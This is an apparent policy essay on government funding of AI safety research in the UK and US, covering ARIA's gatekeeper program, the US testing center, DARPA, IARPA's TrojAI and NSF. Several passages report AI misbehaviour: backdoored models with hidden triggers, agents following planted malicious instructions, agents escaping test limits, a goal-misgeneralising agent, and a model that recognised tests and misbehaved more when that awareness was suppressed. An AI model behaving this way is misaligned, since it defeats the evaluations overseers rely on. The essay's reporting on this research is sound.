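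McCarthy's open-ended 1973 proposal would probably have scored badly on feasibility, although its three short-term promises might have passed. Researchers today face the same danger as McCarthy's group did in 1975, because it is easier to promise a theorem or experiment that will certainly be finished by a given date than one that would settle the larger question.

The Challenge Fund applies similar terms to smaller grants of £50,000 to £200,000. Applicants must also show that the research would not happen without the money.

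### Who decides, and how the money arrives

Each shortlisted applicant to the Alignment Project spent about four weeks improving their proposal with a research sponsor from the institute. A panel that did not include the sponsor then judged the proposal. ARPA lacked this safeguard in 1970, when the managers who had chosen the projects also wrote the case for their relevance.

Each funder in the coalition may score applications by its own criteria, and some pay for awards through their own programs. Amii (2026), an AI institute in Alberta, reports that a Canadian government-backed research program chose and funded four researchers in Canada under the project. With several funders, one can pay for work that another finds uninteresting. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft sell the kind of systems that the grants are meant to make safer, and they could prefer research that helps their products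 to research that exposes problems with them. Nothing in the published awards suggests that they have done so, and one award went to LawZero for a project that offers an alternative to the systems these companies build.

The institute considers the proposed length of each project case by case. It pays monthly in arrears, once researchers have reported on their milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. Waiting a month for the money is easy for a university but harder for a small non-profit, which has to cover salaries in the meantime. When the work ends, the institute's staff review a final report to see whether the project achieved the agreed outcomes.

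IPTO's milestones had few consequences in the 1960s, so modern milestones look much stricter. In practice, their strictness depends on what the sponsor accepts as a milestone when the two sides agree on the plan. A surprising result can still meet a milestone that only requires a report on what an experiment found, but if the milestone is a particular finding, researchers have a reason to avoid experiments that might not produce it.

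The institute has also dropped its plan for a second round. In February 2026, ministers expected one that summer, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. By August, a notice on UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated, without giving a reason, that the institute was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026", although it expected to offer other academic grants. More than 700 unsuccessful teams now had no date for reapplying. Such gaps probably harm a field of this size more than any single funding criterion does, because researchers who are unsure of a next round may move to other subjects.

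### ARIA and the gatekeeper

ARIA gives its program directors more freedom than the institute gives its grant reviewers. Nora Ammann, the current director of the Safeguarded AI program, writes in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that an ARIA program must seek a new scientific or technical ability that could change what people think is possible and bring large economic and social returns, and that is unlikely to arrive without ARIA. None of these conditions mentions security or a particular ministry's mission.

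David Dalrymple, a software engineer known as "davidad", launched Safeguarded AI in 2024 with a budget of £59 million. He wanted to build a "gatekeeper", which Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* defines as an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. The gatekeeper would offer the kind of numerical safety guarantee people expect of nuclear power and passenger aircraft. The Next Web's *‘British DARPA’ to build AI gatekeepers for ‘quantitative safety guarantees’* (2024) reported that ARIA intended to demonstrate the idea in one field by the end of the program.

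For a power grid, the method would work roughly like this:

1. Engineers write a mathematical model of how the grid behaves.
2. They write a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout compared with doing nothing.
3. An AI system designs a controller for the grid, together with a certificate, which is a piece of mathematics showing that the controller meets the specification.
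4. A small, trusted program checks the certificate. Only a controller that passes may run the grid.
5. A monitor compares the real grid with the model and hands over to a simple backup controller if the two diverge.

The method depends on certificates being much easier to check than to find. For example, if a controller halves a grid's deviation *x* from its normal frequency at every step, the function *V*(*x*) = *x*² falls to a quarter of its value each time. This holds for every starting value, so it proves, without simulating each case, that the deviation always shrinks toward zero. Mathematicians call *V* a Lyapunov function. Nobody can write one by hand for a real grid run by a neural network, but an AI system might be able to learn one, and a checker could verify it without relying on the AI that produced it.

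The guarantee is only as good as the model and the specification. If the engineers leave out something that matters, such as how a storm affects the power lines, the proof will still be correct for the model but won't guarantee how the real grid behaves.

### The £18 million award that ARIA canceled

The original program had three parts, and ARIA has since changed all of them.

| Part | Original plan | Position in late 2026 |
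|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models and checking proofs | Language, software and interfaces from many teams | Larger, with money from the canceled award; all funds committed |
| Machine learning | One award of £18 million to a non-profit | Canceled in 2025 |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | First projects run to completion; second phase canceled; new money goes to cybersecurity |

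The machine-learning award was almost a third of the budget. ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, then set an October 1 deadline for the final competition (ARIA, 2025). Shortly before then, Dalrymple told colleagues he would probably choose none of the applicants. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), he recalled that the technology chief replied, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive.

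His reason was that commercial AI had improved faster than he had expected. Each of the last four or five leading models had beaten his forecast, and tests by METR, a non-profit that measures AI abilities, showed a similar trend. He now expected AI companies to produce most of the necessary abilities soon without ARIA's help. If he was right, the award did not meet ARIA's condition that a program fund work that would not otherwise happen. Heilmeier had instead complained that AI lacked a military user.

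ARIA's decision to rely on commercial models has held up well in one respect, since AI models have continued to improve quickly. It also saved ARIA the cost of duplicating them. But ARIA had required the winner to meet strong standards of governance and security, and it gave up the chance to have a public-interest body develop this technology under conditions it set.

The case shows how much power ARIA leaves to a few people. Three or four of them stopped an £18 million competition in a couple of conversations, without an outside review. Teams that had prepared bids lost the chance to compete for the funding, but the program did not spend two more years on something its director no longer believed in. A panel of reviewers would have taken longer to stop the competition, though it might also have delayed the start of such an unusual program.

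### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

ARIA soon changed the applications too, calling off the second phase and turning to cybersecurity. Existing projects could finish, including one by the start-up HASH that models the supply of medicines after interviewing more than 80 people in that industry. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* explains that the original plan had assumed dangerous AI might not become openly available. A safe way of using a powerful model protects people much less if anyone can get such a model directly.

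Dalrymple then became the program's technical adviser, and Ammann, who had helped him run it, took over. In her May 2026 statement of the program's new aims, she adds that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely to come in time. She wants to use the program's tools to make society more resilient instead. The program has thus given up its most ambitious safety goal, building a consensus that powerful AI should operate only through verified gatekeepers.

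Ammann has good reasons for choosing cybersecurity. AI is making attacks easier, and earlier work has shown that proofs can stop them. DARPA's HACMS program, led by Kathleen Fisher, who is now ARIA's chief executive, used software with mathematical proofs of correctness, including a small operating-system core called seL4. The software withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a piloted helicopter. Writing such proofs by hand takes too long for large systems, and AI might reduce the work.

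The change resembles SRI's move from Shakey to the repair assistant, but it went less far, because ARIA's theoretical work grew.

### What ARIA asks for now

ARIA opened the first cybersecurity competition in May 2026 with *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals. Each team that builds software could receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, and a separate team that attacks that software could receive £2 million to £3 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* (2026). ARIA has accepted applications from builders continuously since September. Its *Funding opportunities* lists a total of £20 million for three to six teams.

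Applicants must propose software that matters for security and is good enough for real use. They must state what they assume an attacker can do and back the software's main security properties with machine-checked proofs, with AI central to producing those proofs. They also need a credible route to real-world use, a condition Heilmeier would have recognized. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles, and the attacking team tests each system. ARIA reviews applications every quarter and may decide to fund none, according to the latest version of its *Safeguarded AI*.

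These terms are short and demanding, but they suit the subject. An attack on a piece of software gives a clear result within weeks, whereas no test could have given a clear result that quickly for McCarthy's work on common sense.

The tools part of the program has looser terms. It funds long-term bets, including a common mathematical language for describing systems as different as circuits and epidemics. Ammann compares the most ambitious version of this language to the 1970 relational model, the theory behind most modern databases. She also funds research on who should decide what level of risk is acceptable, which a security-relevance test would not obviously require. ARIA promised that the change of director would not affect these teams' contracts, funding or objectives.

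The program has no numerical target like the one ARPA set for speech understanding in 1971. Ammann wants "credible proof points" and expects to keep revising what counts as ambitious as AI improves. This keeps the goal current but makes it hard for anyone outside ARIA to say that the program has failed.

All the funding runs out at the end of 2027. A cybersecurity team notified of its selection at the end of November 2026 will have time for about seven eight-week cycles. The theorists have had longer, since the program began in mid-2024, but Ammann expects the most important uses of their tools to come after the program ends. She says ARIA has yet to work out, among other things, who will maintain the tools after 2027.

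## US government funding: the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, DARPA and NSF

Several US agencies share the work that the UK gives mostly to its AI Security Institute. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation is a small part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It tests AI models and writes guidance, but it runs no grant competition like the UK's Alignment Project. DARPA and IARPA, its counterpart for the intelligence agencies, fund research on the reliability of AI systems, and NSF funds safety research at universities.

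### From safety institute to standards center

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute within NIST in November 2023. NIST, under an earlier name, had helped DARPA run the shared speech tests of the 1980s. In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST, the institute also drafted guidelines and worked with its UK counterpart to test a model before its release.

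On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called the new body "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science". According to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The complaint fitted the institute poorly, because NIST is not a regulator and the companies had agreed to the tests voluntarily.

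As in Britain, a minister made the change without legislation. The center stayed inside NIST, and NIST (2025) described it to an advisory committee as industry's main contact in the government for testing and joint research. Its tasks appear in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page that carries the center's second new name, from autumn 2026. The center is to:

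- develop guidelines for the security of AI systems and help industry write voluntary standards;
- make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security;
- compare American systems with those of adversaries and follow the international competition;
- look for security weaknesses and hidden malicious behavior in adversaries' systems;
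- work on evaluation methods with the defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
- represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation".

The evaluations are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". "Demonstrable" has much the same effect as "apparent" had in the 1969 law, because it favors dangers that can already be shown over those researchers expect from later systems. Kyle kept alignment research in the UK institute's remit by citing risks that come from the models themselves. The American list doesn't mention such risks, although "such as" allows for others.

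Commercial and diplomatic aims soon took up more of the center's agenda. In March 2026, NIST presented five focus areas to the advisory committee (NIST, 2026). The center would support the use of AI throughout the economy, shape international conditions in favor of American AI, track competition with China, support the secure deployment of American AI, and protect it from adversaries. None of the five mentions harm that an American model might cause without an adversary's help.

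### Ten million dollars and three directors

Congress gave NIST $1.85 billion for fiscal 2026, including at least $55 million for AI research and measurement. In a letter requesting more funding for the next year, House members (2026) said that $10 million of this went to the center. Federal Budget IQ quotes the agreement as saying "up to $10,000,000", which sets a maximum but does not guarantee that amount. By comparison, the $3 million a year that ARPA committed to speech understanding in 1971 would be about $24 million in today's prices.

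The center's share could grow. In a June 2026 budget presentation, NIST (2026) proposed $17.0 million more for AI in fiscal 2027, partly to expand the center. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programs from $843.9 million to $729.2 million, so the administration was favoring AI while shrinking the agency overall. Congress sets the amount each year, so the center can't easily promise anyone several years of work.

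Leadership changes have probably harmed the center as much as its small budget. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report of November 8, says that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement, apparently Chris Fall, whom MeriTalk described as newly appointed in early May, resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since served as acting director, and other staff have also left.

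### Testing agreements and published results

In May 2026 the center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it tests, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the Commerce secretary's directions and President Trump's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that the agreements let the government evaluate models before and after release and do related research. They cover most of the leading American developers, but a company can leave if it dislikes the terms.

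The center also works with outside groups, including the non-profit OpenMined and the data company Scale AI, through cooperative research agreements. Under these agreements, a federal laboratory may contribute staff, equipment and expertise but cannot pay its partner. Outside researchers therefore need other funding, which favors companies and well-funded non-profits over university groups with untested ideas.

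What the center and its partners published after June 2025 falls into two groups, evaluations of particular models and work on methods.

| Date | Publication | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Evaluation | Models from the Chinese company DeepSeek |
| May 2026 | Evaluation | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| Summer 2026 | Evaluation | GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai |
| October 2026 | Benchmark, published by Scale AI | How far models help with chemistry that has both harmless and harmful uses |
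| November 2026 | Draft guidance | How to measure the help that AI gives a person |

All three evaluations are of Chinese models. In the first, AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks. This finding is useful to a company choosing a model, and it also served the administration's aim of promoting American AI. The center also tested American models under its agreements, but the public has seen much less of those results.

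DualChem, the chemistry benchmark from the center's partnership with Scale AI, has 600 questions, which experts selected and reviewers with doctorates checked. Scale AI tested about 30 advanced models on it. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that they answered about half the questions correctly, with the best models near 67 percent. More worryingly, models often recognized that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway, and their willingness to answer did not depend on how the risks compared with the benefits. Scale AI keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train models on them. The partnership began in February 2025, before the institute was renamed, so this first benchmark took about 20 months.

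### Classified tests and the halt in publication

On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on the security of advanced AI. It gave the Treasury and the secretaries of defense and homeland security 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring what advanced models can do in cyberattacks. The National Security Agency (NSA) was to act for the defense secretary, and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency for the homeland security secretary. Those setting up the process were to consult NIST, through the Commerce Department, among others. The order also let the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

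A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the center. On June 26 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to the national cyber director and the White House science adviser about reports that officials had told the center to stop publishing its findings (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open results help other researchers, and that the center's published work on DeepSeek had helped American companies avoid unsafe products. He did not object to the NSA's role, but asked the White House to let the center publish "to the extent possible".

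The halt was probably not complete at first. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, a week after the newspaper report, and the center's assessment of it still appeared on NIST's website. The order may have applied mainly to American models, or officials may have made an exception for a Chinese one. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports on AI safety had stopped, and the Associated Press wrote in November that the center had "stopped publishing its research". That description is too broad if "research" includes guidance on methods, which the center was still publishing that month.

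Justifying safety research on national security grounds helps to win funding, as it seems to have done in Britain, but the change shows that it also gives security agencies a reason to control the results. ARPA's relevance statements of 1970 rarely had this effect, and the AI researchers kept publishing. A test of whether a model can break into computer networks is more sensitive than a program that proves theorems, so some secrecy is reasonable. But if only the NSA and the developer see a result, outside scientists cannot check the method, and the center loses its main way of persuading them that its tests are sound.

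### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On September 29, 2026, Trump met the heads of six large technology companies, who signed a one-page voluntary accord. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that they promised "four layers of controls and audits", including internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and board reviews. Trump called this "tremendous self-policing". The administration has not said how it will check compliance, and none of the layers CBS News describes depends on the government's testing center.

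The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* pointed out that scientists use the term for an AI that surpasses people at every mental task. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Unlike the 2025 name change, this one did not alter the center's stated tasks.

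The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on October 4, may matter more. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Its vice chairs are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, whose job is the modern version of John Foster's. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the reported charter gives the force 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. Members are also to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches.

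Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics feared that officials might soften findings to suit the technology industry, while others thought closer ties to the president could bring the center more attention and money. Both could happen. An agency that depends on one powerful patron can grow quickly but can also lose its funding quickly, as IPTO's researchers learned.

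The center still works on methods. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft issued on November 24 and open for public comment through February 22, covers how to measure "uplift", the help an AI system gives a person beyond what he or she could already do. Another recent document from the center gives practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. Such incidents, in which agents escaped the limits of a test, have little to do with foreign adversaries. The center was therefore able to take up a problem missing from its 2025 list of risks once the problem could be demonstrated.

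Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, who had complained that the Force lacked a lasting strategy with congressional authorization, was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI. According to press reports summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), her version would expand the reporting of safety incidents and require audits where AI systems help build their successors. Such a law could give government evaluators a firmer position than voluntary agreements have.

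### DARPA and the search for guarantees

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made a more exploratory proposal, recommending that DARPA, with CAISI and NSF, lead a program on AI interpretability (understanding how a model reaches its results), control (keeping a system within set limits) and robustness (resistance to deliberate interference). The plan had no budget, but it treated these subjects as useful to defense, which few of DARPA's directors in the 1970s would have said about basic AI research.

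DARPA was already working on a closely related question. Through its AI Quantified program, which it announced in 2024 under the mathematician Patrick Shafto, it is investigating whether mathematics can guarantee what an AI system will and will not be able to do. Engineers usually rely on tests instead, but even a perfect test record does not rule out failures. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, the chance that it makes no mistakes in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives a value of *p* close to 3/*n*. After 1,000 perfect trials, an engineer can thus be 95 percent confident only that the system fails in no more than about 0.3 percent of cases.

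The calculation holds only if future cases resemble the trials. A vision system that passed its tests in clear weather may fail in fog, and the formula can't estimate how often. Military users often face conditions that nobody tested, so DARPA wants a theory that predicts performance beyond the test set. The program separates three levels of the problem: whether a system can handle one specific problem, whether it can handle a class of problems, and which problems naturally belong together, so that success on some would justify confidence about the rest.

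The third level is the hardest and the closest to the problem McCarthy faced in 1975, when his group could not show that progress with theorems would carry over to everyday life. A successful theory of natural classes would let researchers check whether such progress carries over. It could also make milestones more informative, because passing a test would provide evidence about the larger goal.

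DARPA planned AI Quantified as a program of about three years in two phases. Some teams develop the mathematics and others build evaluations to test it, which reduces the risk that a team will choose an evaluation it can easily pass. Both proofs and experiments can count as results, and researchers can publish most of the work.

DARPA's program managers still begin by answering Heilmeier's questions, and they have to persuade the director before there is any money to apply for. Applicants face a milder test. Under its standard calls for proposals, DARPA judges scientific merit first, then "potential contribution and relevance to the DARPA mission", and then cost. The second criterion requires only that the work could contribute to the national technology base. This is much closer to the "potential relationship" of the 1970 law than to the "direct and apparent" one of 1969.

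The manager also has more power than a reviewer at the UK institute. Government experts score the proposals, but the manager shapes the question, recommends the winners and can end a project between phases. Most managers serve only a few years, so a theory that needs a decade of work depends on a successor who is also interested in it. DARPA has dealt with this by running a sequence of programs instead of a permanent one. A program on defending AI systems against deception ended in 2024, and the next year DARPA began SABER, which aims to create a model team for assessing how well AI on the battlefield stands up to an enemy. SABER's value to the military is easier to explain than AI Quantified's.

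### IARPA's TrojAI and a published score

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), founded in 2006 on DARPA's model, began its TrojAI program in 2019 to find out whether someone inspecting a finished AI model can tell if its training was tampered with. Intelligence agencies use models that others have trained, and tampering can leave a hidden behavior that appears only in special circumstances, so the model passes ordinary tests.

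The work was organized around a shared test run by NIST, like DARPA's speech evaluations after 1984. In each round, NIST gave the teams a collection of models and told them which ones had been altered. The teams built detectors, which NIST then tested on models the teams had never seen.

A detector had to give a probability that a model had been altered. Its score was the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it assigned to the correct answer. A detector that always gave 50 percent would score ln 2, or about 0.693. The target was half of this, about 0.347, which a detector would reach by giving the correct answer a probability of about 71 percent each time. The score heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. Giving the correct answer a probability of only 1 percent would add 4.6 to the total before averaging, enough to offset many good answers.

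This target was better than the one ARPA set for speech understanding in 1971, because everyone knew in advance how NIST would calculate the score and nobody could choose an easier version of the task. Teams met the target in several rounds, but each round covered particular kinds of model and alteration, and a detector that did well in one could do poorly in the next. A good score therefore showed that a detector could find known kinds of tampering, but it didn't show that an agency could trust any model it received. IARPA partly addressed this limitation by changing the task over time from image classifiers to language models.

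IARPA's program manager for TrojAI decided which teams to fund, and the Army Research Office, which had applied the 1969 Mansfield Amendment very literally, handled the contracts. SRI was among the contractors. NIST published the rankings and many of the test models, so researchers without a contract could use them too. An intelligence agency paid for years of open research on AI security, which suggests that a security purpose does not in itself require the secrecy surrounding the 2026 tests. TrojAI could be open partly because its models existed only for the experiment, whereas an attacker could immediately use a real finding about a commercial model.

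### NSF's safety program

In 2023 NSF opened the first US government grant competition dedicated to AI safety, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. The program had $20 million, part of it from the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and its partner Good Ventures, and NSF awarded $10.9 million in the first year. Grants could reach about $1.5 million, far more than NSF's typical computing grants of the 1960s, even after adjusting for inflation.

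NSF required applicants to show that safety was the purpose of the work, and it excluded projects that would make a system safer only as a side effect of better performance on ordinary tasks. Researchers had to define safety for their system and say how they would obtain evidence of it, by proof or by experiment. NSF also invited methods for inspecting a model's internal logic to find behavior that outside testing would miss. This was quite a strict relevance test, but it concerned a scientific problem rather than the mission of a ministry or an army, and theoretical work could qualify without an account of who would use it.

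Outside scientists reviewed the safety proposals, and NSF officials chose among them. Peer review had worked badly for AI in the 1960s, when reviewers disagreed about what good work was. A separate competition reduced this problem because safety proposals competed with one another instead of with established branches of computer science. But the competition depended on a special partnership. Without a dedicated call, safety researchers can apply to NSF's general computing programs, where reviewers may see the subject as a minor specialty.

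NSF has dropped other subjects more openly. In April 2025 it began canceling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, and it ended more than a thousand, mainly on diversity and misinformation. AI safety was not a stated target, but some projects on how AI affects people's beliefs could fall under misinformation. The UK institute, by contrast, was still studying human influence after it changed its name.

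The larger threat is a cut to NSF's whole budget. The administration's request for fiscal 2026 would have cut the agency by more than half, to $3.9 billion. Congress refused, and the administration tried again the next year. Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* gives the request for the group of science agencies that includes NSF and NASA as $22.8 billion, 31.3 percent less than Congress provided for fiscal 2026. A cut on that scale would probably hurt safety researchers more than any rule about relevance.

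A proposed cut to NSF's budget can affect researchers even if Congress rejects it, because universities that expect less funding may admit fewer doctoral students before the vote. In 2025 the administration also pressed NSF to pay more grants in full upfront instead of year by year. This protects grant winners from later cuts, but it uses up the year's money sooner, so fewer new projects are funded.

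## Which AI safety research passes a relevance test, and what protects the rest

In 1969, Congress required defense-funded research to have a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function, but in 1970 it required only a potential relationship. Officials who fund AI safety research on security grounds still have to choose between these standards when they decide how closely a project must relate to its use. The choice hardly matters for some kinds of safety research, but it determines whether others get any funding.

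### Five kinds of safety research

The table gives the strongest claim researchers could honestly make to a national-security funder for each of five kinds of work. The strict reading is from 1969 and the loose reading is from 1970.

| Research | Strongest honest relevance statement | Strict reading | Loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests for cyber and biological misuse | We measure whether a model can help someone break into defense networks or make a biological weapon, so that defenders can prepare. | Passes | Passes |
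| Robustness | An enemy will try to fool any AI system the armed forces use. We find out how and make it harder. | Passes if it concerns a particular system | Passes |
| Interpretability | Officers who act on a model's advice need a warning when its reasons are bad, and investigators need to know why it failed. | Passes for tools, fails for general study of how models work | Passes |
| Alignment of highly capable systems | A capable system with the wrong goal can pass its tests and then do more damage than a weak one. Nobody can safely give it authority until we can detect the problem. | Passes for AI agents already in use, fails for later systems | Passes |
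| Theory without a current system to test on | Tests may not be enough once AI systems outperform the people checking them. Proofs might be, but the mathematics takes years. | Fails | Passes if the official is patient |

Misuse tests are easy to justify as militarily relevant, because people defending against an attacker want to know how a model could help him. A funder under pressure to show results may therefore prefer them to all other safety research, although they measure a danger without reducing it.

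Robustness research serves a specific military function when it protects a particular system from an enemy. For example, a project might keep a target-recognition program from mistaking a disguised truck for a bus. A theorem about all image classifiers does not serve a specific function, though it might eventually improve more systems.

Interpretability has had an official relevance statement since June 2026. *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's guide for university teams, describes the program the agency now runs with NSF and CAISI, as the AI Action Plan had proposed. DARPA wants methods that show which internal mechanisms cause a model's decisions and how those mechanisms behave under stress, so that operators can predict and audit the decisions. It also wants to measure success with benchmarks tied to military missions.

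A tool for an operator passes even the strict reading, but much interpretability research aims to find out how neural networks work, not to serve an operator. DARPA leaves some room for such research by noting that the same tools might extract new scientific ideas from models trained on scientific data, though it treats this as a secondary use. The strict reading could also favor the wrong tools. DARPA warns that automated explanations may be "fluent but unfaithful", and an operator might well prefer a fluent explanation to an accurate one.

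*Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, makes the strongest security case for alignment. It distinguishes misalignment from ordinary unreliability. More capability usually helps an unreliable system, but it may only make a misaligned one better at pursuing the wrong goal. Tests can also miss misalignment. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent on obstacle courses where a coin was always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right.

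The argument for military relevance passes a strict reading of the test when the research concerns AI agents that agencies already use. DARPA's list includes containing an agent that works with files at several classification levels, so that it cannot leak secrets from one to another, and building models that stop and ask for guidance when they are unsure. The argument is weaker for later systems. Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* points out that companies correct their models by having people review the answers, which depends on the reviewers being more perceptive than the model. A strict official could reply that no military operation yet depends on a model that is more perceptive than its reviewers.

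An official could also accept the whole argument and still decline to fund the research. According to the Defense Department's January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by CNAS, "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Licklider had the same problem in 1975, when he could explain why AI mattered to the military but could not produce a military buyer.

Theoretical safety research fails the strict reading of the relevance requirement because researchers cannot honestly name the military function a theorem will serve. The best argument for funding it is that tests of AI systems are becoming harder to trust, while a proof about a system would hold whether or not the system recognized a test. According to CNAS, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 Anthropic model, indicated in over 80 percent of cases on some alignment tests that it might be taking a test, compared with less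 than 10 percent for its predecessor. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, the model misbehaved more often.

A loose reading of the relevance test connects such a theorem to a military use in about the three steps that Donald MacArthur described in 1969. The theorem leads to a method, the method leads to a safer system, and the armed forces use the system. The same steps would justify nearly any theorem about machine learning, so the loose reading admits all five kinds of research and leaves the choice to the program manager.

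### Open and specified calls

Funders can also control research through the wording of a call for proposals. The best causal evidence comes from the Air Force's part of the Small Business Innovation Research program, which funds research and development at small firms. The usual competitions asked for specific technologies, such as a durable conductive coating to replace silver paint on aircraft. From May 2018 the Air Force also ran open competitions, in which firms could propose any technology they thought the service might need.

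*Opening up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of competition. In both, three evaluators scored each proposal independently, and the available money determined the number of winners. Firms just above the cutoff therefore resembled firms just below it, and any later difference between them probably came from the award. The main sample contained 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won before. The researchers followed them until early 2023.

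They estimated that winning a conventional award lowered a firm's chance of later getting a Defense Department contract outside the program by 8.6 percentage points. They used these contracts as a sign that the military had adopted the firm's technology. The estimated effect of winning an open award was 20.0 points higher, a net increase of 11.4 points.

| Later outcome | Effect of winning an open award | Effect of winning a conventional award |
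|---|---|---|
| Defense contract outside the program | +11.4 points | None that is statistically significant |
| Venture capital investment | about +12 points | None |
| At least one patent | +8.9 points | Slightly negative |
| A highly original patent | +7 points | None |
| Another award from the same program | None | Higher, though the evidence is weak |

The contract effect is large, at 69 percent of the sample's average rate, but its margin of error is wide. Open awards did better even though they were smaller, at about $50,000 for three months compared with $150,000 for nine months. One of the study's four authors worked for the Air Force, which had an interest in the reform's success, but the method leaves less room for a favorable interpretation than comparing selected cases would.

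Open competitions attracted younger firms from places like Silicon Valley, so differences between the firms, rather than the open format, might explain the result. Howell and colleagues tested this by looking at 507 firms that had applied to a conventional competition before trying an open one. Among these firms, winning the open award still raised the chance of a defense contract by about 15 percentage points. They also found that, within conventional competitions, winning in a less specific topic led to more and better patents than winning in a narrow one, and the narrowest awards seem to have reduced patenting.

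These results apply only partly to university research on AI safety. The program funds applied, unclassified work by firms with something to sell. Under an open call, a firm did not have to meet a specification, but it still faced a relevance test because it had to find an Air Force partner who might buy its product. The hope of that sale probably explains much of the effect, since a small award could help a firm raise money from investors. A group working on alignment theory has no product and no prospect of a large contract.

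These outcomes are also a poor fit for research. Patents, investment and contracts within a few years are reasonable measures for a start-up, but SRI's A* algorithm would have scored badly on all three because its main commercial uses came decades later.

One finding does carry over to AI safety. The benefit of open awards for later defense contracts was 16.4 points among firms outside the aerospace and defense industry, compared with 9.4 in the comparable full sample. Openness helped most where outsiders knew of possibilities that the Air Force did not, and officials can hardly know in advance which AI safety methods will work.

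### What it costs to move a scientist

A relevance test may also push researchers toward subjects they would not have chosen. The National Institutes of Health sometimes sets aside $2 million to $3 million for a narrow topic such as pediatric brain tumors. The economist Kyle Myers studied this funding in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020) and found that it takes a substantial sum to make scientists change direction even slightly.

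Myers looked at how much money each competition offered, how closely its topic resembled a scientist's earlier work, and who applied, and inferred how much money would make up for a given change of subject. His article for a general audience, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), put the price of a 30 percent change at about $4 million, more than any of the agency's common grants. Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) reproduces the summary of an early draft, which put the cost of a small shift at about $1 million more a year, or four times the usual funds.

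Familiarity with the topic affected who applied far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top one percent for similarity to the topic raised the chance of applying about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. Winning applicants published more than comparable losing applicants, and their work was closer to the requested subject, but both effects faded after four to five years.

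Targeted competitions seem to have attracted more productive scientists, which may more than cover the extra cost, and Myers does not conclude that funders should leave scientists alone. The early draft found that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were about equal.

Research quality may suffer too. A study of millions of papers and patents found a "pivot penalty", in which work has less impact the further its author has moved from their earlier research. An anonymous reviewer, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), praised the study's data but thought it had neglected the benefits of moving and other explanations for the penalty, such as journals' changing preferences.

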